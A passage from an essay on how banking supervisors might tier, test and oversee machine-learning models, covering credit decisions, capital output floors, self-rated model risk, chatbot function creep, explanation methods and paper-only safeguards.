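Closing people's accounts based on the same alerts alone would be unacceptable. An investigator would first have to see what looked suspicious, check it against other evidence and let the customer respond. The customer would then need much fuller reasons. The same model therefore belongs in a low tier when it pauses a payment and a high tier when it helps close an account.

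**Consumer credit**

A waiver from a banking supervisor wouldn't remove any legal right the applicant has to an explanation, so the bank would still have to work out what to tell her. This makes an opaque model less attractive for credit than for the other uses, especially when a points table does nearly as well.

Evidence of performance also arrives slowly, since borrowers may take a year or more to default. The bank should therefore monitor the inputs as well as the results. The CBUAE standards require a bank that takes over another to pay particular attention to combining their historical data, which is where the error occurred in the loan example.

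**Bank capital**

A bank's capital is the owners' money that absorbs its losses. Some banks are allowed to calculate the minimum they need with their own models, and a lower figure lets them lend more with the same capital. Customers don't need individual explanations of this calculation, but supervisors need to know that the bank hasn't chosen a model just because it gives a low figure. International bank supervisors warned in 2001 that a black box that staff don't understand gives no confidence in its results.

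Tests can't settle the matter, since severe recessions are rare and a model may have seen only one or two. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest a compromise, in which banks could use complex models only for certain kinds of risk and loans, or under a stricter output floor than the one in Basel III, the current international capital rules. An output floor is a minimum based on the supervisors' standard method:

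$$K = \max\left(K_{\text{model}},\; c\,K_{\text{standard}}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the required capital and $c$ is the floor. Suppose the standard method requires £100 million and the bank's model only £50 million. Basel III's floor, once fully in force, is 72.5%, so the bank would need £72.5 million. The real floor applies to the bank's total, so this example assumes the bank has only one set of loans. With a stricter floor of 90%, it would need £90 million.

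If the model is badly wrong and the bank really needs £100 million, the stricter floor reduces the shortfall from £27.5 million to £10 million, and no one has to understand the model. But if the model is right, the bank has to hold £40 million more than it needs, so it has less reason to build a better one.

### Firms that rate their own risk

A bank that sets its own tiers can avoid strict requirements by giving a model a low rating. The PRA's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025) describes firms whose ratings didn't match their own policies. For example, a policy might rate every AI model as at least medium complexity, while the firm's list of models rates some as low. The PRA also pointed out that a technique can look minor in each portfolio but pose a large risk when the firm uses it in many.

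Supervisors can respond by checking the ratings, as the PRA evidently did, and by setting some of them in advance. The CBUAE lets banks group their models into tiers but reviews the results. It requires the top tier for models that forecast capital or estimate losses on large loan portfolios. The EU's AI Act goes further by listing high-risk uses in the law. This response is weakest in the United States, where banks can ignore the guidance without criticism.

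A firm may rate a model honestly and still measure the wrong risk. The Federal Reserve guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and judges a model's importance by its purpose and its effect on the bank's business. Wrongly refusing 401 good borrowers might cost a large bank very little. OSFI's approach is better because it includes effects on customers among the factors that firms may use. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues noticed that existing rules for managing models didn't explicitly cover a firm's responsibility to the customers its models affect, and thought they should. A supervisor could require two ratings, one for harm to the bank and one for harm to customers, and apply whichever is higher.

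### Minor tools with major uses

A bank approves a chatbot for looking up policies. A loan officer asks it whether income from self-employment counts, then starts pasting in applications and asking whether to approve them. This is function creep, because the chatbot is now used for advice on credit decisions, which nobody tested it for.

Under the Canadian guideline, OSFI expects firms to record the approved uses of any model with more than negligible risk, check that the model stays within its original scope, and review its rating when its use changes materially. The Federal Reserve guidance recommends further analysis before a bank extends a model to a new use.

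These measures work only if somebody notices the change, and the loan officer may not see it as a change. Munipalle warns that a model outside the bank's normal operating systems can be riskier than its rating suggests, because the usual controls may no longer work. Technical limits are therefore more reliable than a written list. The bank could stop the chatbot from opening customer files and block questions that contain applicants' details. It could also read a sample of staff questions and delete the sample soon afterwards.

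### The most explanation from the least explainable models

Existing rules usually count complexity as a source of risk, so an opaque model in an important role gets a high risk rating and more demanding checks. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find this somewhat ironic, since explainability then matters most for the models that lack it. CDBF concludes that supervisors who applied the rules strictly would in effect prohibit the most advanced models.

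In consumer credit, this apparent paradox seems to be a reason to use a simpler model. People who are refused credit need good reasons whether or not the lender's software can supply them, so a lender whose software can't has chosen the wrong software. The objection is stronger where an opaque model performs much better and somebody can check its results, as with fraud alerts. Supervisors could address it by basing the amount of explanation required on the stakes alone, and the amount of testing on the model's complexity.

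Strict demands may also encourage banks to produce explanations that look adequate but mislead. The PRA presented staff research that tested SHAP, LIME and two other methods on data where the true importance of each feature was known. Many features were correlated, as they often are in real data. Each method was applied to four types of model. The most important feature was ranked first in only five of the 16 combinations, and a feature whose true rank was 35th appeared in the top three in eight.

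The PRA concluded that these methods are likely to mislead people about how a model behaves. That may be too harsh. All eight cases involved the two types of model built from decision trees, whichever method explained them. Those models may have relied on the unimportant feature as a stand-in for others correlated with it. If so, the explanations accurately described how the models worked, even though they were a poor guide to the world, and a bank should worry about the models as well.

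### Safeguards that exist on paper

A bank could meet the conditions for a waiver by writing a monitoring plan, naming a human overseer and describing a circuit breaker, even if none of them worked. The experiments on loan and hiring decisions give good reason to doubt that the human overseer in particular would be effective. The Canadian guideline lets a firm approve a model with known weaknesses if it has measures to compensate for them, but OSFI also accepts a justification from the people involved with the model, which is easy to provide.

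The PRA found that firms' policies often tied the frequency of monitoring to a model's tier but mostly set no numerical limits. It thought checks every six months might be too infrequent for a model that keeps adjusting itself. It suggested measurable triggers for retesting a model, fallback models approved in advance and, in extreme cases, kill switches.

Supervisors can test safeguards like these more easily than they can judge an explanation. They could ask the bank to switch off its credit model on an ordinary working day and see whether the fallback works. They could also slip fake applications with known errors into the queue and count how many the overseers catch. The bank would lose its waiver if it failed.

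A numerical trigger might have caught the faulty merge. If 30% of applicants normally have short credit histories and the figure jumps to 45% in the week after a merge, the bank should stop refusing people until it knows why. But if the 401 applications arrived over several years at a large bank, the change would be too small to set off the trigger, and the bank would have to compare records from before and after the merge.
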